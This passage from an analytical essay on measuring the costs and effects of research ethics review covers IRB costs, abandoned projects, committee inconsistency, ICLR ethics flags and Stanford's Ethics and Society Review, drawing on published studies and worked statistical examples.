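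Her finding about staff and members also depends on the weakest part of the survey method. *Determining the Costs of Institutional Review Boards* describes a comparison of survey answers with site visits to some of the same institutions. The two methods gave similar total costs but significantly different costs for staff and for board members. The survey method therefore seems adequate for total costs, but the 12-fold ratio is less reliable.

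The average cost of a review also overstates what an institution would save by skipping one. *The Cost of Institutional Review Board Procedures in Multicenter Observational Research* uses the average cost per action to price extra reviews of a substance abuse treatment study. The researchers' university board had already approved the study, but all eight participating medical centres insisted on their own full-board reviews. If one centre had skipped its review, it would still have paid the same staff and rented the same office. Savings close to the average cost are possible only when enough reviews are eliminated for an office to cut staff or give them other useful work.

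### What researchers spend

An IRB office can't see how long research teams spend on its paperwork. In *The high costs of getting ethical and site-specific approvals for multi-centre research*, Barnett, Campbell and colleagues (2016) measured this time for two of their own studies in Australia.

| | Hand hygiene study | Hospital cleaning trial |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 50 | 11 |
| Ethics committees | 24 | 11 |
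| Staff hours on approvals | 6,786 | 601 |
| Salary cost | A$348,000 | A$25,000 |
| Share of study budget | 38% | 2% |
| Share of time on repeat applications | 75% | 90% |

The hand hygiene study mostly involved surveying nurses. One committee wanted 30 paper copies of the application, over 7,000 pages in all, although it knew that another committee had already approved the study. Two hospitals thought the project was routine quality improvement and asked the team not to apply.

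The 38% is the less reliable of the two shares. Staff on the cleaning trial logged their hours as they went, but the team estimated the hand hygiene hours afterwards from employment records and guesses about how people had divided their time. Even so, the hand hygiene study took about 136 hours per hospital, compared with 55 for the cleaning trial, and poor recall can't easily explain a gap that large. Barnett and colleagues suggest that some committees rated the hand hygiene study as high risk, and that the team had learned from it by the time of the cleaning trial.

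The totals leave out the chief investigators' writing time, the hours of hospital and committee staff, and fees such as the A$660 that one committee charged, but they include each hospital's own permission process, which is separate from ethics review. They therefore understate the cost of all approvals and overstate the cost of ethics review alone.

Barnett and colleagues argue that committees have a strong incentive to reduce risk and little incentive to save researchers' time, because committees don't lose that time themselves. This plausibly explains the repeat applications, and it suggests that committees would behave differently if somebody published researchers' hours next to the committees' own.

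### The government's estimate

When the US health department revised the Common Rule in 2017, it had to estimate the costs and savings. Its analysis, in the Federal Register (2017), multiplies the hours each person spends on a review by an hourly wage and doubles the result to cover benefits and overhead. For the first full-board review of one protocol, the figures come out like this:

| Role | Hours | Hourly wage (2015) | Cost after doubling |
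|---|---|---|---|
| Institution officials | 0.52 | $49.17 | $51 |
| IRB administrators | 3.64 | $65.29 | $475 |
| IRB administrative staff | 3.91 | $17.41 | $136 |
| Board chairs | 0.91 | $50.06 | $91 |
| Other voting members | 2.70 | $50.06 | $270 |
| Researchers | 13.65 | $37.13 | $1,014 |
| **Total** | **25.33** | | **$2,038** |

The estimated cost of all 675,390 yearly reviews of non-exempt projects is about $780 million a year. Researchers' time accounts for 56% of that, so an institution that looked only at its IRB budget would miss more than half of the cost.

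These inputs are less precise than they look. The hours come from a 1998 survey for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which the department still considered the best available in 2017. The department also admitted that many of its other estimates rested on anecdotal evidence. The wages are rough because it used lawyers' salaries for IRB administrators and college teachers' salaries for researchers. The hours also don't quite match the department's own description. It says voting members account for 31% of the time on the board's side, which would be about 4 hours rather than 2.7.

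The department also assumed that a full-board review takes twice as many hours as an expedited one, which conflicts with Sugarman's survey. Sugarman found that expedited reviews cost more on average and attributed this to senior people doing them. Higher pay can't reconcile the assumption with the survey, because nobody in the department's table earns even twice the average wage on the board's side.

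The department's own staffing figures suggest that $780 million is too low. It counted 10,197 full-time IRB administrators and staff, who would work about 21 million hours a year. Based on the hours per review in its table, reviews would take only 2.5 million of those hours, or 12%. Staff also do other work, including handling exempt projects and changes to approved ones. But at the department's wages, employing all of them would cost about $1.4 billion a year before counting anyone else's time.

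The department used the hours mainly to value reviews that the revision would remove. For example, wider exemptions would remove about 74,000 reviews a year. These reviews would cost about $85 million a year at 2015 wages, or $93.6 million by the department's figure, which allows for wage growth. Small guesses have large effects in this kind of calculation. The department assumed that researchers spent 15 minutes compiling the grant application that came with a protocol and that each main reviewer spent 30 minutes reading it. On these assumptions, dropping the requirement to compile and read the applications would save $326 million over ten years, or 17% of all the savings the department claimed for the revision.

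The department assumed that eliminating an hour of review would save an hour of work. One institution that already used outside IRBs objected that its own office had saved nothing, because someone still had to deal with each outside board. In response to such comments, the department halved the time it expected researchers to save when a single IRB replaced several, which cut the estimated benefit by 27%, but it did not change the estimated savings for the boards.

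Overall, the department estimated savings of $1.9 billion and costs of $528 million over ten years. It listed better protection of participants as a benefit but did not quantify it. It listed no loss of protection from removing the 74,000 reviews, so it effectively assumed that they protected nobody. That assumption may be nearly right, since the exemptions mostly cover low-risk work and boards could spend the time on riskier studies. The accounting table also has no entry for research that starts sooner or for projects that researchers had abandoned because of review. If those effects are large, the department underestimated the reform's benefits.

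### Burden that adds no protection

Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, searched for all existing data on the costs of IRB review and found 52 studies. They defined burden more narrowly than a full cost account would, counting only costs that add nothing to participants' protection. Their definition includes time spent reformatting a consent form for a second board but excludes time spent fixing a dangerous dose.

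They concluded that the burden is real but that the evidence is too limited for a valid estimate of its size. The studies showed that boards differ in efficiency, that waiting for approval has delayed some projects, and that boards asked for different and even competing changes to identical protocols. But nobody was gathering systematic evidence nationally. A more basic difficulty is that measuring burden in their sense means counting wasted hours, which requires knowing which hours protected somebody.

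Silberman and Kahn made one exception for multisite studies, finding that review by several local IRBs is likely to be burdensome. This makes sense even without a measure of protection, because most of the work repeats what another board has already done, as the Australian studies illustrate.

NIH has required a single IRB for its multisite studies since 2018, and medical centres routinely hand over the review of industry trials to independent boards, according to the think tank IFP. Cost surveys from before these changes therefore describe a different mix of work than local boards do now. They can't show whether the single-IRB requirement saved money, and *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research* finds insufficient data to compare single and local review on quality, efficiency or use of resources.

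### Four ways to abandon a project

The psychologist could give up on her study at several points, and each would leave a different trace.

| What she does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Withdraws the application during review | A file with no decision |
| Gets approval but drops the study | An approved file with no participants |
| Redesigns the study to avoid review | A different project, often exempt |
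| Never proposes it | Usually nothing |

Withdrawn projects are the easiest abandoned projects to count, but approval rates and median turnaround times can leave them out. The ethics committee at Mahidol University in Thailand approved 85% of clinical studies, usually after asking for revisions. *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* notes that this rate excludes 13 withdrawn studies and seven still pending. Researchers withdrew some of the 13 themselves, and the committee closed the others because the researchers had stopped replying. Some of those who stopped replying may have given up because of the review, while others may have lost their funding.

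IRB records can also be used to identify dropped projects. *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research* compared 144 Northwestern University studies that closed without enrolling anyone with 704 that had enrolled participants. After their first review, the 144 studies generated another 607 submissions to the IRB, including yearly reviews, safety reports and revisions, even though they had no participants to protect.

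The IRB can't be blamed for all 144 studies that closed without enrolling anyone. About 22% of studies reviewed by the full board closed this way, compared with 12% of those that had expedited review. Heavier review might have discouraged some researchers, but full boards also get more of the difficult clinical trials, which can fail because a sponsor pulls out or too few patients qualify.

If the psychologist redesigns her study, she might fall back on the exempt version, in which healthy students solve puzzles with the chatbot. Researchers would learn much less about depression from it, but an IRB would record only a quick, inexpensive exemption. The loss is the difference in value between the study she did and the one she wanted to do, and there may be no record of the one she wanted to do.

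Some abandoned projects were reckless, and the regime was right to deter them. A count of abandoned projects should therefore include a short description of each, so that independent reviewers can judge which would have been worth doing.

### What surveys can't show

Asking researchers is the obvious way to find projects they never proposed. Surveys have covered related questions, but none of those described below can give a national rate.

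*Dealing with Ethical Concerns in Suicide Research* reports Australian researchers' experiences with ethics committees. After addressing the committee's concerns, 94% could proceed with their study. About half said the process had improved the study, and one in five said it had harmed it. The percentages fit a sample of 33, in which about two people did not report that they could proceed. The sample is so small that the true share of similar researchers in that position could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 20%. The question covered only submitted applications, so the results exclude people who had avoided the topic altogether.

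In *Factors Affecting Student Satisfaction With an Undergraduate Research Project*, five students (8%) mentioned difficulties with ethics approval. Some had projects delayed by a rejection, and others said the requirement had put them off collecting their own data. This is direct evidence that review changes which projects people choose. But the 8% figure combines delay and avoidance, and undergraduates with a deadline may give up more readily than professional researchers.

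Low response rates are an even bigger problem. *Evaluation of a University's Institutional Review Board Based on Campus Feedback* reports a survey at Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia that got 175 responses, a rate of 8%. Nearly 60% of the responses came from undergraduates, and only about 40 responses came from faculty. Suppose a survey with this response rate found that 20% of respondents had abandoned a project because of review. The true share would be 1.6% if none of the people who didn't respond had done so, and 93.6% if all of them had. The truth would lie well inside that range, but we couldn't tell where from the survey alone.

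Surveys of abandoned research can be biased by who responds, and a larger sample would not fix this if the same kinds of people stayed silent. Researchers with a grievance may be more likely to answer, which would raise the estimate of how much research was abandoned because of review. Those who left research, or moved to a field that needs no review, may not be on the mailing list, which would lower it. Respondents also have to guess whether they would have done the project without the review. Many projects are abandoned for several reasons at once, and it is more comfortable to blame the paperwork than to admit that the idea was weak.

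### Better counts

A review body can start counting proposals before they reach its board. The Israeli military's research office advises on every proposal before the IRB sees it, and *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* accounts for all 377 proposals from 2013 to 2015. The office exempted 35, stopped 13 that it considered unfit, and sent the other 329 to the board, which exempted eight more, rejected 19 and approved 302. A published record that began with the board would have omitted the 13 proposals the office stopped.

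Other review bodies could go further by numbering each inquiry and unfinished draft and recording what became of it. An electronic system already holds many of the drafts. The record would show when researchers tend to drop projects, such as after reading the list of required documents or after the first request for changes, but not why.

Interviews can help explain why researchers stop working on a draft application or withdraw a submitted one. Someone outside the review body should contact them soon afterward and ask whether they moved the project elsewhere, changed it or gave it up. A random sample of 50, with repeated attempts to reach each person, would be more informative than an open survey with hundreds of volunteers. The interviewer should also talk to researchers who abandoned exempt projects, since some projects fail under even the lightest review.

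Neither method covers people who never made contact. The best evidence about them would come from a change in the rules. Suppose a country exempts a category of study from review, and the number of new studies in that category rises from 200 to 260 a year. Over the same period, studies in a similar category with unchanged rules rise from 400 to 440, or 10%. Without the exemption, we would expect the first category to have grown by about 10% too, to 220 studies. The extra 40 are an estimate of how many studies the old rule prevented each year.

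The estimate holds only if the exempt and non-exempt categories would have grown at the same rate without the exemption. It may also be distorted if researchers postponed studies until the exemption began or relabelled existing work to fit it. The count of studies has to come from sources outside the review body, such as grant records, trial registries or published papers, because newly exempt studies may no longer appear in its files.

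The 2017 US revision is difficult to evaluate with this method because it changed exemptions, yearly reviews and consent forms together, and its single-IRB rule took effect in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted clinical research. Australia is a better case. According to Barnett and colleagues, four states agreed in 2013 to accept each other's ethics reviews of multi-centre clinical trials, and in 2015 they extended this to most other human research. An evaluator could compare the number of new trial sites in those states with the number elsewhere in Australia, before and after each date.

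### Research that leaves the regime

Researchers can also avoid a regime by doing the same project somewhere else. The psychologist could take her chatbot study to a company that the Common Rule doesn't cover. The university's IRB would have one fewer difficult project to review, but patients would face the same risks or greater ones.

A review regime's figures look better when difficult projects move elsewhere. Suppose a board reviews 100 projects a year, of which 80 are simple and take 10 hours each and 20 are difficult and take 60 hours each. The average is 20 hours. If ten of the difficult projects move elsewhere, the average falls to under 16 hours, although nobody works faster. If one difficult project in ten injures somebody, the board's expected number of injuries falls from two a year to one, but only because the other injury now happens outside its records.

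An institution can also reduce its IRB's workload by changing its own policy. A Cato Institute article reports that nearly 80% of projects at the University of Chicago's social science IRB had private funding, personal funding or none. If the university had stopped sending such projects to the board, the board's workload would have fallen sharply. Anyone comparing the years before and after would need to know how much research the university did in total, which an IRB's own files don't show.

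## Rejections, modifications and whether they change the research

An IRB's files record the board's decision on every project that reached it, so an evaluator can easily calculate how often the board rejects projects and how often it requires modifications. The rejection rate does not show whether the board is rigorous or lax, though many people would take a high rate as a sign of rigour and a low one as a sign of laxity.

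### Rejection rates

Suppose two boards review the same 1,000 projects, ten of which are dangerous. One rejects exactly those ten. The other rejects ten at random, so it catches 0.1 dangerous projects on average and has about a 90% chance of catching none. Both boards have a rejection rate of 1%. A third board might reject nothing but protect people as well as the first, by requiring modifications that make all ten dangerous projects safe.

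Changes in the rejection rate over time are just as hard to interpret. If a board rejected 40 of 1,000 projects last year and 10 of 1,000 this year, its members may have become lax, its applicants may have become more careful, or the researchers with the worst designs may have stopped applying.

Other records can help tell these explanations apart. If applicants have improved, their first drafts should contain fewer problems. Someone can check this by rereading a mixed sample of old and new applications without knowing their years. If the board has deterred researchers, submissions should fall relative to the amount of research the institution does. If neither has happened, a lax board becomes a more likely explanation, and the board could test for this with mock protocols.

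The rejection rate also depends on where counting begins. The Israeli military's IRB rejected 5.8% of the proposals it received, but the rate rises to 8.5% if the count includes those the research office had already stopped.

Talking with researchers can also lower the rejection rate. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) cites a study in which researchers who attended the committee's meeting were more likely to be asked for changes instead of being rejected. A committee that invites researchers to its meetings might therefore reject fewer projects than one that reviews only written applications, even if both apply the same standards.

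### Coding modifications

Committees approve only a minority of applications outright. *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* compares six UK committees that tried out a new staff role with 18 that did not. Before and during the trial, both groups approved between 26% and 33% of applications at the first decision. A committee could count the changes it asked for in the rest, but correcting a spelling mistake would then count as much as correcting a dangerous dose.

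A board can make its modifications more informative by coding each one according to what it changes: the risk to participants, their consent, the scientific design, or only the wording. It should also record whether the researcher carried out the change. For the psychologist's chatbot study with patients in treatment for depression, the record might look like this:

| Board's request | Code | Evidence that she did it |
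|---|---|---|
| Have a clinician read the transcripts every day | Risk | Clinician's dated log |
| Screen out people at risk of suicide | Risk | Screening records |
| Tell participants that a clinician will read what they write | Consent | Signed consent forms |
| Add a comparison group that doesn't use the chatbot | Scientific design | Published paper |
| Correct the spelling in the questionnaire | Wording | Final questionnaire |

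An office that reported only "five modifications" would give no hint that two of them might prevent a death and one fixed some typos.

The codes need rules for borderline cases. For example, replacing "may cause discomfort" with "may make your depression worse" changes a few words, but it should be coded under consent because it could change a patient's decision. Two people other than the reviewer who asked for the changes should code a sample independently, since reviewers may overrate their own requests.

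Scientific design needs its own code so that people who disagree about whether boards should deal with it can use the same data. *An analysis of decision letters by research ethics committees* (2011) describes a proposal that UK committees confine themselves to ethical issues and leave the quality of the science to others. Someone who agrees would count a demand for a comparison group as burden, while someone who thinks it is wrong to expose patients to a study that can't answer its question would count it as protection.

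Checking whether researchers carried out the changes takes more work, because the approved protocol proves only that the psychologist agreed to them. The clinician might read the transcripts for a week and then stop. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that review before a project starts is insufficient, partly because some researchers treat it as a formality. A board need not revisit every project. If it audited 30 of last year's risk modifications, chosen at random, and found that researchers had carried out all of them, it could be fairly confident that the failure rate was below 10%.

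### What boards ask for

A few studies have coded modifications in a similar way, though they mostly examined documents and not what researchers went on to do. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a US body that works on how trials are run, summarises one by Ravina and colleagues in its 2021 literature review on single IRBs. They examined the consent forms of a 42-site Parkinson's disease trial in which 37 sites used their local boards. The forms had an average of 5.2 local changes per site, and 76% of the changes involved the institution's standard language, so only about one change per site could have reflected anything specific to the trial or to local patients.

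Local editing can also make consent forms worse. *Consent form heterogeneity in cancer trials* (2013) finds that forms seem to become longer and less readable as they pass from the national groups that organise cancer trials to local IRBs. A board that adds a page of legal text has modified the consent form, but patients may understand it less. The coding should therefore record whether a change made things better or worse, as well as its type.

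Angell and Dixon-Woods (2009), in *Do research ethics committees identify process errors in applications for ethical approval?*, analysed UK committees' letters about applications that were not approved at first review. They found procedural violations, such as missing signatures, in 74% of applications, missing information in 68%, slip-ups, such as typos, in 44%, and discrepancies between documents in 25%.

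These figures don't prove that committees care only about paperwork, because a letter that mentions both a missing signature and a dangerous dose counts towards the 74%. Missing information can also be serious if it concerns the dose. But office staff could catch a missing signature before the board meets, and if three-quarters of applicants break a procedural rule, the rule itself may be confusing.

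*Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) codes 54 letters about 18 applications by ethical issue. Informed consent caused the most trouble, followed by scientific design and conduct, then the care and protection of participants. This ranking may reflect how easy consent forms are to criticise as much as how important they are. Every study has a form, and any reader can suggest a clearer sentence in it, while noticing that two drugs interact may take a specialist.

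### Several boards, one project

Comparing how boards handle the same project should show whether they ask for different things. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* finds that 61 of just under 200 studies of research ethics review examined variation between boards. One of them, *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (2001), by Silverman, Hull and Sugarman, compared IRBs that had reviewed a common protocol for a trial of artificial ventilation. The reading level of the consent forms ranged from eighth grade to beyond the end of high school. The forms also differed in how fully they covered the basic elements of informed consent.

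Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006), in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee Decision-Making*, ran a more controlled comparison in the English Midlands. Three committees each reviewed the same 18 applications over a year. For each application, one committee was in charge and wrote to the applicant. The other two received the application among their ordinary work, with nothing marking it as a dummy. The three committees agreed on 11 applications and disagreed on seven. In one case, one committee rejected the application, another ruled it outside its remit, and the third asked for changes or more information.

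The study measures agreement with kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement expected by chance. With the one outright approval counted as a request for changes, any two committees gave the same decision about 76% of the time. But 43 of the 54 decisions were requests for changes, so committees choosing at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 66% of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here about 10 percentage points out of 34. The published figure is 0.286, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.73. Eighteen applications are too few to tell whether the committees agreed well or no better than chance.

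Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same application to 12 UK committees whose members didn't know their decisions would be compared. The trial would test whether stopping milk feeds during blood transfusions protects premature babies from a serious gut disease. Doctors already use both approaches, stopping feeds and continuing them. The trial would enrol babies unless their parents opted out.

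Nine committees approved the trial after requesting changes or clarification, and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid. Four of the nine had raised no concern about opt-out consent. The committees agreed much more about the parents' leaflet, with ten of the 12 objecting to a sentence that suggested babies outside the trial might face more risk.

England's Health Research Authority also runs exercises in which committees know that others are reviewing the same project. Trace and Kolstoe analysed two of these alongside the trial in premature babies.

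| Project | Committees | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 requested changes, 6 rejected |
| Sleep boxes for newborn babies | 20 | 15 requested changes, 5 rejected |
| Feeding during transfusions | 12 | 9 approved in the end, 3 rejected |

The first two projects might have had fewer rejections if the committees had been able to question the researchers, which the exercise did not allow. Some committees also seemed to raise extra issues because they knew it was an exercise, while others raised surprisingly few.

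When nine committees approve a project and three reject it, at least three of them are wrong, assuming the project is either acceptable or unacceptable. If it is unacceptable, the nine that approved it are wrong. The error rate for that application is therefore at least 25%, but the split doesn't show which committees made the errors.

Two boards may disagree without either making an error, because they serve different populations or work under different laws. The committees that rejected opt-out consent may have given parents' control over enrolment more weight, relative to the benefits of a larger trial, than other committees did. Angell and colleagues distinguish differences in moral judgement, which may be unavoidable or even desirable, from those caused by carelessness or conflicts of interest, which regulators should try to remove. Neither the split nor kappa can separate the two kinds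 of disagreement. The committees' reasons might, but Trace and Kolstoe found that similar discussions in the minutes led to different decisions, with no clear explanation.

Agreement between boards proves even less, because they can miss the same dangers. Two boards that each catch 70% of dangerous projects, independently of each other, will disagree on 42% of those projects, while two boards that approve every dangerous project will never disagree on any of them.

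The same problem affects the consistency score that Trace and Kolstoe propose. They call an issue a "top theme" if more than half the committees raised it, and a committee's score is the share of the issues it raised that are top themes. Average scores for the three projects were 0.23, 0.35 and 0.32, and only one committee scored above 0.5. This is good evidence that committees spend much of their time on points that most others don't consider worth raising. But if a committee raises five top themes and also spots a lethal flaw that every other committee missed, its score falls from 1 to 0.83, even though finding the flaw was the most useful thing any committee did. Trace and Kolstoe say that detecting inconsistency doesn't show whether it should be avoided.

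Inconsistency between committees weakens protection when researchers can resubmit a rejected project elsewhere. Gale and colleagues suggest that researchers who get an unjustified rejection should resubmit to another committee with a detailed defence. That is reasonable for a good trial, but researchers with a dangerous project can do the same. If each committee independently catches 70% of dangerous projects, and rejected researchers can try a second committee, only 49% of dangerous projects are rejected both times.

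### Ethics flags at an AI conference

Researchers can easily submit a rejected AI paper to the next conference. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes every submission and its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so outsiders can follow what happens next. Few IRBs publish comparable records. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) used the ICLR records to study whether authors changed their research after a reviewer raised an ethical concern.

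ICLR reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions and found that reviewers had flagged 2,498. Of these, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The team then searched a database of scholarly papers for later versions, using titles, authors' surnames and terms from the abstracts. They read 601 likely matches and confirmed 446 as resubmissions.

For each pair, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted a revision as a change to the research only if it altered procedures, such as consent or access to data, or methods, such as data or experimental design. They classed rewriting the limitations section or toning down a claim as rhetorical.

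| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

Authors changed the research in 76 cases, or 17%. Some added safety evaluations or checks for leaked data, some removed information that identified people, and some introduced consent or IRB review. In the other 83%, authors ignored the concern or changed how they wrote about it.

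The study also offers some evidence about why. In 25 review histories, authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions from the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and a different panel at the next conference might not notice it. Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to interviews, but only three accepted, too few to show how common their views are. One said reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared the process to a coin flip.

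The 17% is a useful measure of what happened to these 446 papers, but a much weaker measure of how often ethics flags change research.

First, abandoned projects are missing, and Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore underestimate the flag's effect. They found no resubmission for 1,411 of the 1,857 papers (76%). Some authors may have dropped their projects because of the flag or because of poor technical reviews. Others may have needed more time, since 1,100 of the 2,498 flagged papers came from 2026. The share of the 1,857 projects that the flag changed or stopped could range from 4%, if it affected none of the 1,411, to 80%, if it ended all of them.

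The search for resubmissions may bias the figure in the same direction, because it ranked candidates partly by how closely their titles and abstracts matched the originals. A team that rebuilt its project in response to a flag would probably write a new title and abstract, which would make the resubmission harder to find.

The lack of a comparison group could instead make the figure too high, because authors revise rejected papers whether or not anyone raises an ethical concern. If 10% of similar unflagged papers also gained a new safety evaluation or tighter data access between versions, the flags would explain only about 7 of the 17 percentage points. An evaluator could test this by pairing each flagged paper with an unflagged one from the same year, on the same topic and with similar scores, and coding both for the same kinds of change.

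A sentence added to a paper after a flag can describe something the researchers were already doing. Nishi and colleagues classed six of the 25 cases they read closely as practices that already existed. For example, an author who adds "our IRB approved this study" may have had the approval all along.

The study doesn't assess whether the flags were correct either. Probably some of the 217 unchanged papers drew groundless concerns, such as when a reviewer misunderstood the data, and authors were right to ignore them, while others had real problems that went on to publication. The results would be more informative if independent experts had rated how serious each concern was before anyone looked at the resubmission.

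Even a perfect flag would have arrived after most of the work was done. Authors could still remove names from a dataset, but asking thousands of people for consent afterwards would be expensive and perhaps impossible. Nishi and colleagues recommend an ethics submission before the full paper. They also want authors who resubmit to another conference to confidentially disclose earlier flags and how they responded, which would make it harder to escape a valid concern by changing venue.

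### Review before funding at Stanford

Before AI research begins, Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) examines its risks to society. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year. A Stanford institute that funds AI research agreed not to release a grant until the researchers had completed the review.

Applicants write a statement, often about a page long, on the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also explain which design decisions will reduce those risks. Bernstein and colleagues added this second requirement after early applicants named risks and then argued that the risks were unlikely. At least two faculty members from different fields read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some applicants to respond before it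 makes a recommendation to the funding programme, which makes the final decision.

In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked 16 of them, or 39%, for a response. It eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, it also identified risks that the applicants had not mentioned, so the rejection rate of zero is not enough to show that the review was lax.

The case studies give a better idea of what the requests achieved. One team was building AI tutors, and the panel worried that the system would concentrate on students who were easy to retain and neglect those likely to drop out. The panel also worried about teachers' jobs. The team committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present and to testing the system with diverse groups of students, and someone could check both commitments later.

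Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, and employers could use them for surveillance. The panel asked for specific design features to address this risk. The team described how it would protect data and promised to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper. The panel accepted this. Under Nishi and colleagues' rules, the change would count as mainly rhetorical if the researchers did nothing beyond writing those explanations.

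Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 smaller projects and got answers from 23 projects. Of those who responded, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research, as did 67% of those the panel had asked for a response. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects that did not answer, the overall share would be about 38%, and if it influenced all of them, about 72%.

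The interviews produced a lower figure. Of 16 researchers from 15 projects, four could name a concrete change they had made because of the review, and two of those described significant changes. One was considering reorganising the whole project around privacy. Six others said it was too early to name a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five said the review had changed nothing. The last said the panel's concerns might have led to changes if they had not involved data the team had already collected.

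### Self-report and observed change

Stanford's 58% and ICLR's 17% come from different kinds of measurement, so comparing them doesn't show that early review works more than three times as well. Early review is still probably better placed to change research, and the Stanford researcher who had already collected the data is a small example of why.

The Stanford survey asked people whether the review had influenced them. "Influence" can include a conversation with a colleague or a decision not to try something, neither of which would appear in a document. The answers also depend on people's memory and on their willingness to tell a programme connected with their funding that its review was useless. Bernstein and colleagues point out that they had no record of researchers' attitudes beforehand and that a few researchers had applied because of the review, so the group may have been unusually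 receptive.

Nishi and colleagues compared two versions of a paper, so their results don't depend on anyone's memory or politeness. But comparing documents can't show why something changed. It also misses anything authors changed before the first version, including changes they made because they expected reviewers to object. One Stanford interviewee described spending time thinking up bad uses for the team's technology to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel. Comparing the submitted proposal with the final paper would miss any changes the team made as a result.

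The psychologist's study could produce either kind of error. If the board's questions made her think harder about suicide, she might say that the review had influenced her design, even though she had already planned to screen participants. If she had added the screening the night before she submitted because she knew the board would ask about it, a comparison of her first submitted and final protocols would show no change, even though the review regime had caused her to add the screening.

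The samples also differ. Nishi and colleagues studied only papers that a reviewer had flagged and that were not accepted at ICLR, while Stanford surveyed everyone with a smaller grant, including researchers whose projects raised little concern with the panel. The figure of four in 16 interviewees is more comparable to the ICLR figure than the 58% is, because it counts changes that people could name, but nobody checked those four changes against a document.

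An evaluator could collect both measures on the same projects. The ESR already holds the original proposals and the researchers' commitments, and Bernstein and colleagues planned to revisit projects each year through the researchers' grant reports. Someone outside the panel could compare each proposal with the resulting papers, code the differences, and ask the researchers which differences the review had caused. Proposals that the institute funded before the ESR existed could serve as a comparison group, since researchers wrote them without expecting a review.

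## Harms prevented and the missing evidence from IRBs

A change to a protocol protects people only if someone would have come to harm without it. Suppose the psychologist's clinician reads the chatbot transcripts every day, as the board asked, and none of the 300 patients attempts suicide. The board's files would contain the same documents whether the daily reading saved a life or all 300 would have been safe anyway.

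### Why prevented harm is hard to count

An injury usually produces medical notes and a report to the board, and sometimes a lawsuit, but when a board prevents an injury, the only record is at most its request for a change. An evaluator can judge whether that request was sensible. Relias Media's *Participant Protection Is IRBs Mission but Difficult to Measure* gives the example of a study whose questions might distress people, where the board should have made sure that a trained professional was on hand. Lee, who suggests this kind of check in the article, concedes that it "will not directly answer the question about what we prevented".

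Serious harm is also rare, so chance has a large effect on any one board's record. Suppose four participants in 10,000 suffer a disabling injury under a mediocre board, and a better board would cut that to two. An institution that enrols 5,000 people a year would average two such injuries a year under the mediocre board and one under the better board. But the mediocre board would have one injury or none in about 41% of years, and the better board would have two or more in about 26% of years. An evaluator would need about 118,000 participants under each board to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. This institution would take more than 23 years to enrol that many under one board.

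GAO notes that it is also difficult to separate an IRB's contribution from the work of sponsors, institutions, investigators and research staff. Many large trials also have a monitoring committee that examines results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial early.

Suppose 100 proposed trials have a dangerous dose. The sponsors' own doctors would catch 80 of them, and the board independently catches 70% of the dangerous trials it reviews. If the board reviews all 100 first, its files will list 70 dangerous trials stopped. But the sponsors would have missed only 20 on their own, and the board catches 14 of those, leaving six. The board's protective benefit is therefore 14 trials, a fifth of the number in its files.

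### Counts of injuries

The best-known attempt to count research injuries directly is *Injuries to Research Subjects* (Cardon, Dommel and Trumble, New England Journal of Medicine, 1976). It surveyed 331 investigators by telephone about the roughly 133,000 people who had taken part in their research over the previous three years.

| | Research not meant to treat the participants | Research that included treatment |
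|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 93,000 | About 39,000 |
| Temporarily disabled | 37 | 937 |
| Permanently disabled | 1 | 13 |
| Died | 0 | 43 |

About one in 2,500 people in research without treatment suffered a disabling injury, and about one in 40 in research with treatment suffered a disabling or fatal one. Cardon and colleagues suggested that research without treatment may be no riskier than everyday life, and that research with treatment may be no riskier than treatment elsewhere. The figures support the first claim better than the second, because patients in treatment studies were already ill and the survey did not follow similar patients outside research. The answers also depended on investigators' memories and on their willingness to blame a patient's death on their own study.

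Even if every answer was accurate, these rates don't measure how often harm would occur without review. The health department's advisory committee on research protections, SACHRP (2023), notes that federal guidelines for protecting research subjects had applied to institutions with NIH funding since 1966, so many of Cardon's investigators had probably worked under some form of committee review. If review prevents any harm, the rate without it would have been higher than the survey found, but the survey doesn't measure how much higher. The survey also counts injured participants rather than harmful projects, so 40 injuries could have come from 40 projects or from one.

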